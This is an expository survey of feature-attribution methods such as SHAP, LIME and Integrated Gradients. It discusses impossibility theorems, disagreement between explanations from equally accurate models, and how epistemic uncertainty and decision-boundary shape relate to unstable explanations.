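In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A complete method has the sum property. A linear method, in their sense, treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. SHAP with independent fill-in meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients for suitably smooth models.

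We can see how the proof works in a model whose only feature is an applicant's debts. Suppose one applicant's debts produce log-odds of 2 and the average log-odds are 0, so SHAP attributes 2 to the debts. If we change the model only for people with very different debts, until the average rises to 2, SHAP attributes 0 to this applicant's debts, even though the model's output is unchanged for this applicant and everyone with similar debts. Raising the average to 4 would make the attribution −2.

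The theorem generalises this example. For any behaviour near a record and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and a feature attribution equal to that number. The proof constructs such a model by adjusting the slope of a straight line outside the neighbourhood until the average gives the chosen attribution.

The attributions in this example change only because the base value does, but the version of the theorem for several features doesn't require the base value to change. One model can have attributions (2, 0) and another (0, 2) while both have a base value of 0 and log-odds of 2, so differences in confidence or base value would not explain the disagreement. The two models can also respond identically to small changes in either feature, and the features need not be correlated.

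Bilodeau and colleagues use the theorem to limit what anyone can infer from an attribution. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in debts would raise or lower the score. A test based on the attribution has a sensitivity and a specificity, which measure how reliably it recognises each of the two behaviours in the worst case. For any such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

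The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the record and that the baseline data include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the record with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Sufficiently large neural networks with ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, meet this condition. Linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

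The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for it but say that these would need a different proof. The theorem also does not cover LIME or plain gradients, because they are not complete. The gradient reliably shows whether a differentiable model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature.

The worst case might also be rare among trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a much simpler class of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

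They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular. They tested whether attributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the network was sensitive to that feature at all. Each feature varied by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

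These tests concern small changes, whereas SHAP compares a record with a whole population. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a common use of SHAP than against the way it calculates its values.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail for much simpler functions than those in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because a single group of correlated features is enough to make it fail. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. If the bank treated debt and repayments as one feature, both of its models would give that feature an attribution of 2 under either kind of fill-in. The disagreement would disappear, but an applicant would no longer learn whether to change their debt or their repayments.

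Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For a model with ten features whose output cannot change too fast, they calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. One query to each model is enough to tell the debt and repayment models apart, because lowering an applicant's repayments but not the debt changes only one model's score.

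## How often same-label models receive different explanations

The debt and repayment models are artificial, but models trained on real data also receive different explanations when they give a record the same label. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared SHAP rankings in 93,510 cases where two models had given a record the same label. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of these cases and below 0.3 in 18.0%. Other researchers found a good deal of disagreement even between neural networks that differed only in their random seeds. Few of them recorded how confident the models were, so most of this evidence can't show whether a confidence gap accounts for the disagreement.

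### Tree models and linear models

The study trained five models on each of 24 tabular datasets, with 208 to 45,211 records and 4 to 856 features. Three were boosted-tree models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), which add small trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The other two were a random forest, which averages many independently grown trees, and a logistic regression. All five used default settings. Average accuracy was between 0.818 and 0.827 for the tree models and 0.792 for the logistic regression.

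For each dataset and each of three random seeds, the study kept the test records that all five models gave the same label, an average of 68.3%. It compared all ten pairs of models on each record, so the 93,510 comparisons come from only 9,351 combinations of record and seed. The test sets contained far more records, about 9,000 per seed in the largest dataset alone, so the study must have explained only a sample. It does not describe how it chose that sample.

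Dropping a third of the records probably removed many uncertain predictions, because models are most likely to disagree about labels when their scores are close to the threshold. The 35.4% therefore comes from a more confident set of predictions than a bank would see in practice.

The explanations for pairs of tree models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree model and the logistic regression. The difference was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Among the tree models, pairs of boosted models averaged between 0.71 and 0.73, while a boosted model and a random forest averaged about 0.60.

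The explanations often disagreed about the features that people look at first. On 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% had no top-three feature in common. Among pairs of a tree and a linear model, 87.6% differed in the top three and 55.6% had a correlation below 0.5. If the 55.6% rate also held for all 24 datasets, about 22% of the comparisons between two tree models would need a correlation below 0.5 to produce the overall rate of 35.4%.

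Rates also varied between datasets, from 12.3% for banknotes described by four features to 61.4% for texts described by 856. The study cites this contrast as support for its theorem about interactions between features, but it reports no measurements of those interactions. The larger number of features in the text data could also lower the rank correlation on its own, through noise in the ranking of minor features.

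The study reports the wrong Spearman correlation for one of its examples, a defendant in the COMPAS data whom both models classify as high-risk. XGBoost gives prior convictions a weight of 0.38, age 0.24, charge degree 0.18, juvenile felonies 0.11 and sex 0.09. Logistic regression gives age 0.42, prior convictions 0.29, sex 0.16, charge degree 0.08 and race 0.05. The study reports a correlation of 0.30, but ranking the six named features by these weights, with the unlisted feature last in each case, gives 1 − 72/210, or 0.66. This is above the study's threshold of 0.5, so the pair would not count as a substantial disagreement, even though the main reason changes from prior convictions to age.

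### Whether the explanations were comparable

Part of the disagreement may come from the explanation methods, because the study used TreeSHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. TreeSHAP calculates attributions exactly from the structure of the trees. Kernel SHAP estimated them from 1,000 altered copies of the record being explained, which is not many for a dataset with 856 features.

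Sampling noise therefore affected every comparison between a tree and a linear model but none between two tree models. Variance in the study was 0.007 across repeated Kernel SHAP runs and 0.145 across models, so noise probably explains little of the overall gap. But the study does not break these figures down by number of features, and the noise could be much worse in the datasets with the most features. This noise was avoidable, because a simple formula gives the exact log-odds SHAP values of a logistic regression when left-out features are filled in independently of the others.

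The two algorithms may also fill in missing features differently. By default, TreeSHAP uses the training records that reached each branch of a tree, while Kernel SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones. This difference matters when features are correlated, but the study does not specify its settings.

It also does not specify whether SHAP explained probabilities or log-odds. By default, TreeSHAP usually explains the log-odds of boosted trees but the probabilities of a random forest. Kernel SHAP explains whatever output the user gives it, which is often the probability. Switching between these scales can change how the features are ranked, so it may account for some of the disagreement.

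Scale does not appear to be the main cause. If the study used these defaults, the random forest and the logistic regression were both on the probability scale, yet they had the lowest correlation of any pair (0.398). The study also included other linear models, including a ridge classifier and a linear support vector machine, which normally output a signed score instead of a probability. Their average correlations with the tree models were between 0.39 and 0.47.

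How categories are coded may matter more. Each square in the tic-tac-toe dataset holds a cross, a nought or nothing, and the study lists nine features, one per square. If it coded the three possibilities as 0, 1 and 2, a logistic regression would have to give the last one twice the effect of the middle one, while a tree could separate them in any way. Part of the disagreement would then come from the coding, and using a separate yes-or-no feature for each possibility would remove it.

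In the study's example from the Adult income data, XGBoost and logistic regression agreed on the income class of 200 people, but for 99.5% of them at least one of the top three features differed. XGBoost mainly used marital status, relationship and occupation, which all have several unordered categories. Logistic regression mainly used years of education, sex and age, which are numbers or have only two values. One would expect this pattern if the categories had arbitrary number codes. Whatever the cause, the difference would matter for an audit, because sex is among the main reasons for logistic regression's predictions but not for XGBoost's.

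The study also repeated its comparison on five datasets with LIME, this time using one method for every model. The average correlation was 0.658 between two tree models and 0.580 between a tree and a linear model. The gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078, almost entirely because trees and linear models agreed more. The study attributes this to LIME approximating every model with a linear one, which hides some of the differences between them. Using the same method throughout may also have narrowed the gap. Or the gap may have been small on these five datasets to begin with, which can't be checked because the study does not report their SHAP results separately. Rerunning SHAP with the same output scale, background records and fill-in for every model could help distinguish between these explanations.

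### Retraining the same kind of model

To show that the class of model was responsible for the disagreement, the study compared XGBoost with logistic regression, and with a second XGBoost model that had a different random seed, on 20 datasets. All the models used the same training and test split. The correlation was exactly 1.000 for every pair of XGBoost models and averaged 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The study concludes that random variation in training explains none of the disagreement.

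The perfect correlation between the two XGBoost models is almost certainly an artefact. With its default settings, XGBoost uses every training record and every feature for each tree, so models trained with different seeds are identical and get identical TreeSHAP attributions. The same goes for logistic regression's correlation of 1.000 with itself, because logistic regression with the usual penalty has a single best solution.

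This comparison also can't separate the effect of model class from that of the confidence gap. Identical copies of a model give the same score to any given record, so all the pairs within a class had a gap of zero, while the pairs of XGBoost and logistic regression could have gaps of any size. The reported effect size of 2.78 is misleading because it divides the difference in average correlation by a standard deviation pooled over both groups, and one group had no variation. Dividing by the standard deviation of the other group alone gives 1.97. A fairer test would train each copy on a different random subset of the records, so that the copies could differ.

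Neural networks do vary with the seed, and they fit the study's account less well. A further experiment added them to the comparison:

| Pair of models | Average Spearman correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
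| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Explanations from two neural networks agreed only slightly better than those from a neural network and a tree model. The study suggests that training from different starting points leads networks to different solutions, and it describes this result as a limitation of its account. For neural networks, at least, belonging to the same class is weak evidence that two models' explanations will agree.

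Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, had already measured how much the seed alone can change. They used Give Me Some Credit and two other datasets, one on missed credit card payments and one on claims at the insurer Porto Seguro. For each dataset they trained 1,224 logistic regressions and neural networks of two types, using three seeds for each of 408 settings. They kept the 36 models that best ranked bad outcomes above good ones as one group. For a second group, they trained 100 new models that used the best settings and differed only in their seeds.

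SHAP was used to explain predictions for 1,000 applicants from each dataset. Every model was explained with the same random samples to remove noise from rerunning SHAP, so two models with identical scores everywhere would have identical explanations. The table shows how often the explanations of two models in a group differed, with 100 training records as the background. Two sets of top-three features count as different if they contain different features or if a shared feature has opposite signs.

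| Models compared | Difference | Credit card | Give Me Some Credit | Porto Seguro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | Top-three set | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Best models | Top-three set | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| Seeds only | Reversed sign in either top five | 9.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Best models | Reversed sign in either top five | 54.9% | 29.0% | 23.6% |

Changing only the random seed altered the top three features in at least a third of the comparisons. Varying the settings as well made disagreement more common, especially about whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. For example, existing credit lines could count against an applicant in one model's explanation and in their favor in another's.

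Brunet and colleagues also worked out when a sign can reverse in a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty α on its squared coefficients. If the features are independent, a model can have a loss within ε of the best one and still have a coefficient that differs from the best value by up to

√( ε / (average of xₖ² + α) )

where xₖ is the feature's value. With a standardised feature, no penalty and ε = 0.01, this is 0.1. If the best coefficient is 0.05, some nearly optimal models have a coefficient of −0.05 and others have 0.15, so the same applicant's attribution can have either sign. A coefficient of 0.5 could not change sign. Positive correlation between two features widens the range, which is consistent with the effect of correlation in the debt and repayment example.

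These percentages include pairs of models that reached different decisions about an applicant. With the threshold set to accept half of the applicants, two models disagreed about the decision in 4.35% to 12.7% of cases, depending on the dataset and group. These figures give a rough lower limit on how often models that agreed on the decision had different top-three sets. The lowest rate of different top-three sets was 35.6%. If 12.7% of pairs disagreed on the decision and all of those had different top threes, then at least (35.6 − 12.7)/(100 − 12.7), or about 26%, of the pairs that agreed would also have different top threes.

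Müller and colleagues trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger networks on news texts, changing only the starting weights. They kept every network whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, and compared two networks only on records to which both gave the same label. They explained the predictions with five methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. In most cases, they found that the networks used very diverse strategies.

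They also measured how similar the networks' outputs were, which few of these researchers did. The average Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and at most 1, was between 0.002 and 0.032 on the four datasets. For two models with confidences near 0.9, a distance of 0.010 corresponds to a confidence gap of less than 0.01. This suggests that explanations can differ substantially when scores hardly differ. But these are averages over whole datasets, so a few records with large gaps could contribute much of the disagreement. Noise also complicates the Kernel SHAP results. On the news texts, repeated explanations of the same network were still 0.95 apart in Euclidean distance at the sample count used in the comparison.

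Apicella and colleagues asked which source of randomness in training causes the disagreement. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. In a fourth condition, they varied all three. They trained 100 networks for each condition on five datasets, three tabular and two image, and repeated this for four batch sizes. They then selected the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen tolerance of the best, using tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They explained the records with four attribution methods and measured how many of the top features two networks shared when both predicted the same class.

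On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced less overlap than changing the data order or dropout. Varying everything at once gave results similar to changing the starting weights alone. The differences between conditions were smaller for images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because two explanations can easily share some of the top 10% of an image's 3,072 values by chance. However, two explanations that choose their top 10% at random share 10% of them on average, regardless of the number of features. More features only make the overlap vary less around this average.

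Different starting weights also led to more disagreement about labels, even though fewer of these networks were accurate enough for the comparison. The networks' confidence scores probably also varied more on the records where the labels agreed. If so, a larger confidence gap would coincide with less similar explanations. But the researchers don't report confidence for these records, so this is a guess.

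In an earlier experiment, reported in *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations could change significantly with a network's starting weights or the order of its training data. More recently, Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, proposed a way to measure whether accurate models rely on the same mechanism. The method trains one kind of model repeatedly and looks for separate clusters among the explanations. Clusters would be more informative than an average correlation because they could distinguish a few different ways of solving a problem from random variation around a single one. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, neither study controlled or measured whether the models' predictions agreed.

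### Labels that depend on one dominant feature

When one feature provides most of the evidence, different classifiers have less room to disagree about the main reason. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) tested this with multi-label classifiers, which can give one record several labels, such as two topics for the same email. He trained six classifiers ten times on each of five datasets. Two classifiers disagreed on an average of 0.4% to 10.7% of the label assignments, depending on the dataset.

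The low end of this range is less meaningful than it looks because, when most labels are rare, two classifiers that almost always answer "no" will agree almost all the time, even if they rarely agree on the positive cases. The number of songs that received one label for happy music ranged from 26 to 58, depending on the classifier.

White fitted a linear approximation to each classifier's predictions and measured how concentrated its weights were for each label:

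concentration = largest absolute weight / average absolute weight

If ten features have equal weights, the concentration is 1, and if one feature has all the weight, it is 10. He then compared the concentration with how much the classifiers' own feature importances differed:

| Dataset | Labels | Spearman correlation between concentration and disagreement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (emails) | 32 | −0.57 | 0.001 |
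| Genbase (proteins) | 16 | −0.55 | 0.029 |
| Emotions (music) | 6 | −0.49 | 0.329 |
| Yeast (genes) | 12 | −0.19 | 0.549 |
| Scene (images) | 6 | −0.09 | 0.872 |

All five correlations have the expected sign, but only the first two are statistically significant. Those two come from the two datasets with yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word, where a single feature can easily provide most of the information needed to predict the label. For one Enron label, the same word ranked first in the logistic regression, the random forest and the nearest-neighbor classifier. For another label, whose weights were spread over more than 600 words, the logistic regression and the nearest-neighbor classifier shared none of their top 20 words.

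The results are not directly comparable across datasets because White measured disagreement in three ways. He compared the single top feature on Enron and Genbase, groups of correlated features on Yeast and Scene, and the complete ranking on Emotions. Each classifier's importances also came from its own internal procedure, so differences between methods add to differences between models. Each classifier has only one explanation per label, so the results can't show whether two classifiers gave different reasons for a particular email. They do suggest that the concentration of evidence matters for disagreement between models as well as between methods.

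### Which studies recorded confidence

To test whether the confidence gap explains disagreement, a researcher needs both models' scores for every record and must restrict the comparison to records with the same label. None of these studies did both and then related the two models' disagreement to the gap:

| Study | Same label required | Information on scores | Disagreement related to scores |
|---|---|---|---|
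| *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* | Yes | None | No |
| Müller and colleagues | Yes | Average distance between outputs | No |
| Apicella and colleagues | Yes | None | No |
| Brunet and colleagues | No | Variation across models for each applicant | Yes |
| White | No | None | No |

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* states that disagreement is concentrated among records near a decision boundary that the two classes of model place differently, but it reports no test of this. Its evidence is that a reliability score, which averages the correlations between several models' explanations, can predict whether a further model will agree. This shows that some records have more stable explanations than others, but not that the unstable ones are near the boundary. The study could have checked by plotting its correlations against the models' probabilities, although its sample lacked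 the records on which the five models disagreed.

Boosted trees and logistic regression may also differ in confidence more than two boosted models do. The low agreement between trees and linear models could then coincide with large confidence gaps, even if the gaps did not cause it. A gap may leave the Spearman correlation unchanged if both models weigh the features in the same proportions. If the study had recorded the scores, it could have compared tree-tree pairs with tree-linear pairs at the same confidence gap.

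Brunet and colleagues come closest to a direct test. For each applicant, they calculated the epistemic uncertainty across a group of models, here the entropy of the models' average probability minus the average of their individual entropies. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if all the models give the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The researchers compared it with sign agreement on the top five features, averaged over all pairs of models.

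On the credit card and Porto Seguro data, there was no consistent relationship between how much a person's scores varied between models and how consistent their explanations were (Spearman correlations between −0.17 and 0.23). On Give Me Some Credit, the correlations were between −0.34 and −0.58, meaning that applicants whose scores varied more tended to have less consistent explanations. Brunet and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty is not a reliable guide to whether explanations will agree, which is reasonable given that the relationship appeared on only one of the three datasets.

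Their measure is related to the confidence gap but isn't the same as it. The measure is 0.097 (using natural logarithms) for two models with confidences of 0.95 and 0.60, but only 0.074 for confidences of 0.86 and 0.51, although the gap is 0.35 in both cases. The measure also includes pairs of models on opposite sides of the threshold, whose explanations may differ because they support different decisions.

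The relationship on Give Me Some Credit could therefore have at least three sources. Explanations may differ more when two models' confidences are further apart. They may differ more when the models' average score is near the middle of the range, where scores have more room to vary than near 0 or 1. Or the applicants whose scores vary most may simply be those to whom the models assign different labels. A single correlation over all applicants can't distinguish between these possibilities.

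## Variation across models as a predictor of unstable explanations

Brunet and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty due to limited data. If a bank has seen few applicants like the current one, models trained on its past loans can give that applicant quite different scores. Several researchers have asked whether explanations are less reliable for records with high epistemic uncertainty. Most altered the record slightly and checked how much one model's explanation changed. This kind of instability differs from disagreement between two models.

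### Variance and the confidence gap

The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. Each of M models gives the record a probability p for a class, and the estimate is the variance of these probabilities around their average p̄:

U = (1/M) Σ (p − p̄)²

When two models predict the same label, each probability is half the confidence gap from their average, so the variance is the squared gap divided by four. For the bank's models, at 0.95 and 0.60, the variance is 0.35²/4, or 0.031. In a larger ensemble of M models, the variance is (M − 1)/(2M) times the average squared difference over all pairs. Studies of epistemic uncertainty are therefore the closest evidence on the confidence gap, although some pairs of models in these studies may predict different labels.

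High variance is not the same as low confidence. If the bank has thousands of past applicants with nearly identical records and half of them defaulted, good models will all score the next one at about 0.5. Confidence is then as low as it can be with two classes, but the variance is close to zero. The remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric, meaning that more records of the same kind would not remove it. The two kinds add up:

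p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total uncertainty, which depends only on the average probability. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. For the bank's models, 0.1744 = 0.1438 + 0.0306. Gillis (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, cites evidence that additive splits like this one break down for finite ensembles. The equation always holds, but two models can agree by chance, so their variance is weak evidence of how other models would score the record.

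*Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses a related measure when one model both makes and explains the decision. The measure is the average divergence between that model's prediction and those of several auxiliary models. A high value can reveal a confident prediction that would change if the bank retrained the model.

### Attributions across an ensemble

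Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) compared explanations from different models in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained ensembles of boosted trees and of neural networks on data about incomes, criminal defendants and breast cancer. Each member had a different random starting state and a different subset of the training records. They explained the test records with every member and calculated the variance of each feature's attribution across members. For two models, these variances add up to a quarter of the squared Euclidean distance between their attributions.

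They called a record "out-of-distribution" if its score variance was unusually high or its confidence unusually low, so the term refers to the scores and not to the record's features. The table gives the average variance per feature on the income data, multiplied by 1,000.

| Explanation method | Models | Other records | Uncertain records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Boosted trees | 0.07 | 0.39 |
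| TreeSHAP | Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Kernel SHAP | Boosted trees | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | Neural networks | 20.00 | 46.48 |
| SmoothGrad | Neural networks | 20.35 | 19.97 |

With the three SHAP methods, attributions varied four to six times as much for uncertain records. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because SHAP values add up to the score minus the base value. The variances of n attributions must therefore add up to at least 1/n of the variance of that total, and this minimum is higher for records with a high score variance. SmoothGrad, here a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the record, showed no increase on the income data, but its variance nearly doubled on the defendant data.

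Attributions can also vary when scores are the same. The debt and repayment models had attributions of (2, 0) and (0, 2) for the same applicant. Each feature's attribution has a variance of 1, but the two move in opposite directions, so their total has a variance of zero. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a method that uses the variance of each attribution to show which features make a prediction uncertain. It notes that this equals uncertainty about the explanation only under specific constraints. For the debt and repayment models, the method would assign uncertainty to both features even though the models' scores are identical.

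Variance across models doesn't show whether the order of the features is reliable, as *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) argues. If one model's attributions for two features are (0.40, 0.10) and another's are (0.20, 0.05), both attributions vary, but the first feature matters more in both models.

Shaikhina and colleagues advise against using current feature attribution methods on uncertain records, but their other measures support this less strongly. With exact Shapley values, faithfulness (the correlation between attributions and the effect of hiding each feature) averaged 0.00 for ordinary records and −0.01 for uncertain ones, so by that measure the explanations were poor even where the models agreed. Explanations also got worse when the ensemble's confidence was low, and the comparison did not require the models to predict the same label. The results therefore can't separate the effect of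 differences in the models' confidence from the effects of low confidence and conflicting decisions.

Apicella and colleagues conclude from their own networks that similar predictions and similar attributions do not necessarily occur together. But they compared sources of randomness in training, so their conclusion does not rule out a relationship across individual records.

### Stability when the record changes

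The broadest of these studies, by Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, altered the records and kept the model fixed. It used four tabular datasets, on wine quality, dry beans, rice varieties and the location of proteins in *E. coli*, and five kinds of model. Each kind needed its own estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

| Model | Source of the variance |
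|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20 models trained on resampled data |
| Random forest | The forest's 100 trees |
| Neural network | 50 runs with random units switched off |
| LightGBM and CatBoost | A separate random forest |

In the first experiment, the researchers added noise at seven strengths to up to 100 test records. At each strength, they averaged the epistemic uncertainty and, separately, the Kendall's τ between the explanations before and after adding noise. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two averages across the seven strengths and counted anything below −0.6 as strong. Nearly all combinations of dataset, model and explanation method met this threshold. The correlations were stronger for SHAP than for LIME, and stronger for Integrated Gradients than for SmoothGrad. They were about as strong for the two boosted models as for models with their own uncertainty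 estimates. The correlations were weaker on the protein data, and often missed the threshold when the researchers shuffled feature values between records instead of adding noise.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Noise moves a record away from the training data and its explanation away from the original one. If both averages change steadily as the noise increases, the correlation is −1, even if uncertainty has no relation to instability among records with the same amount of noise. The same problem affects the test on photographs of tomato leaves, where the correlation was −1.0 for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad across seven noise levels. One of the adversarial attacks on the neural network had only three strengths, so without ties the correlation could only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

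A second experiment compared individual records. The researchers sorted the test records of the three larger datasets into three equal groups by the random forest's uncertainty, drew 50 from each group, and added the same amounts of noise to all of them. For every dataset and noise level, SHAP rankings were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, slightly less stable in the middle group and much less stable in the high-uncertainty group.

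However, uncertainty in a random forest is closely tied to confidence. If every tree gives a probability of 0 or 1, the aleatoric term in the equation above is zero and the variance is p̄(1 − p̄). This variance is 0.05 when the forest's probability is 0.95 and 0.24 when it is 0.60. The trees in this study could be 15 levels deep, so many probably gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Sorting records by variance may therefore have been much the same as sorting them by confidence. The experiment is good evidence that something about uncertain predictions makes SHAP less stable, but it can't show that variation across models is responsible.

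Mikriukov and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they identify what the model uses. They replaced the top one to five features with the training median and measured the squared change in the log-odds. The change was much larger for records with low uncertainty, which they take as evidence of better explanations. But confident predictions have more extreme log-odds, which can change more when features are replaced, and an uncertain record may have no feature with a large effect. Replacing random features in the same records would be a fairer baseline.

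In a further test, the researchers added columns of random noise to the data and retrained the models. The noise columns received more of the total attribution for uncertain records, which suggests that the predictions themselves rest on weaker evidence. The explanations may still be faithful, because a retrained model can use a noise column, and an accurate explanation would show that.

### Deferring explanations or spending more on them

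If uncertainty predicts instability, a bank could check it before paying for an explanation. Mikriukov and colleagues propose deferring the explanations of the most uncertain records or routing those records to a more expensive method. If an uncertainty estimate takes m evaluations of the model, an explanation takes d, and the bank defers a fraction ν of records, the cost relative to explaining everything is

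q = m/d + (1 − ν)

If estimating a neural network's uncertainty takes 50 evaluations per record and LIME takes 5,000, deferring half the records reduces computation to 0.51 times that of running LIME on every record. The saving matters less for TreeSHAP, which already takes little computation.

The researchers tested deferral on SHAP explanations of the random forest, using 500 records per dataset at ten noise levels. They called an explanation stable if its τ with the original was at least 0.7. The table shows the effect of deferring the most uncertain half. The first column of figures is derived from their reported precision and recall.

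| Dataset | Stable before deferral | Stable among those kept | Stable explanations deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 65% | 73.5% | 43% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

On beans and rice, deferral removed almost every unstable explanation, but it also removed about two in five stable ones. Part of this success may again come from pooling different noise levels, because the noisiest copies tend to have both higher uncertainty and less stable explanations.

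The gain on wine was small. Uncertainty varied less between wine records than between bean or rice records, which made it less useful for sorting them. The researchers attribute the smaller variation to subjective quality ratings. With LIME and a neural network, deferring half the wine records slightly lowered the average τ, from 0.747 to 0.725. The researchers also warn that a random forest may poorly estimate a boosted model's uncertainty where the two models' decision boundaries differ.

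The case for routing uncertain records to a method that uses more computation is weaker, because these experiments do not test whether such a method gives more stable explanations of them. More computation can reduce the sampling noise of Kernel SHAP or LIME. But TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, and its explanations of uncertain records changed more than those of more certain records when the records were changed.

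### The shape of the decision boundary

Explanations may be unstable because the decision boundary, where a two-class model's score is 0.5, has a complicated shape. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who receive the same prediction. If the boundary near them winds, its direction may differ from one patient to the other, and the gradient may rank cholesterol first for one and sodium first for the other. With a smoother boundary, both patients would get similar explanations.

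Their method turns this idea into a number for each explanation:

1. Sample points on the boundary and measure the distance between them along it. On a straight boundary this is the ordinary distance, and on a winding one it is longer.
2. Convert each distance d into a similarity, exp(−λd), which falls as the distance grows.
3. For any two records, average these similarities over pairs of boundary points, giving more weight to points close to each record. Two records near a winding stretch will have a low similarity even if their features are nearly the same.
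4. Use the similarities in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar inputs and also gives the variance of its prediction.

The variance for a new record x* is

V = k(x*, x*) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where K holds the similarities between records that already have explanations, k holds their similarities to the new record, and σ² is the rerun noise in the known explanations. V is high if the known explanations are noisy or come from records that are not similar enough. Hill and colleagues prove that bending part of a boundary made of flat pieces lowers the similarity of every pair of records.

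In tests of the method, simplifying XGBoost models with a penalty on the number of leaves reduced the average uncertainty from 1.573 to 1.158 on census data and from 2.665 to 0.250 on German Credit. The average hardly changed on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the penalty was on a neural network's weights instead. These results show that the measure generally follows model complexity, as intended, but not that explanations with a high V are less stable.

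Madaan and colleagues provide some of that missing evidence for rerun noise. Their rule predicts a stable explanation if the second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% further away than the nearest. When several boundary points are about equally near, each run of LIME may sample different ones, and each point has its own slope. Across two datasets and two methods, the rule identified records with little rerun noise at 89.2% precision and 95.1% recall. The researchers set the cut-off for "little noise" separately for each dataset after looking at the distribution, so the rule might do less well on new data.

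On this account, low confidence is at most a symptom. A record beside a straight boundary has a score near 0.5, but its explanation can be as stable as its neighbours'. Temperature scaling changes a two-class model's confidence without moving the boundary. The account also concerns one fixed model. To apply it to the bank's two models, we would have to also assume that equally accurate models have different boundaries where data are scarce. Their scores and explanations could then differ for the same reason, without the confidence gap causing the disagreement.

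### Uncertainty that more data would not remove

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose rejecting an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, because the model has too little relevant data for the explanation to mean much. When only aleatoric uncertainty is high, they propose showing a counterfactual, which is a similar record with a different label. When both are low, they propose showing an attribution.

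They measured the stability of SHAP by the largest change in the attribution φ relative to the change in the record, over small changes of up to ε:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A higher L means a less stable explanation. As aleatoric uncertainty rose, L tended to rise and the distance to the nearest training record with a different label tended to fall. The shorter distance follows almost by definition, because aleatoric uncertainty is high where the classes are mixed.

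The first result suggests that explanations can be unstable where models predict similar probabilities near 0.5, which would be an effect of low confidence without a confidence gap. However, L depends on the size of the attributions. If SHAP explains probabilities, attributions change most near 0.5 because saturation is weakest there, even if the features stay in the same order. Repeating the test with a rank measure would show whether the order also becomes less stable.

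### Explanations that look right to people

*Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) studied plausibility, how closely an explanation matches the reasons people would give. An explanation can be faithful or stable without being plausible. When LIME showed that a text classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host", the explanation was useful because no person would choose those words. A method that always highlighted an applicant's bankruptcy would be stable and often plausible, even for a model that ignored bankruptcies.

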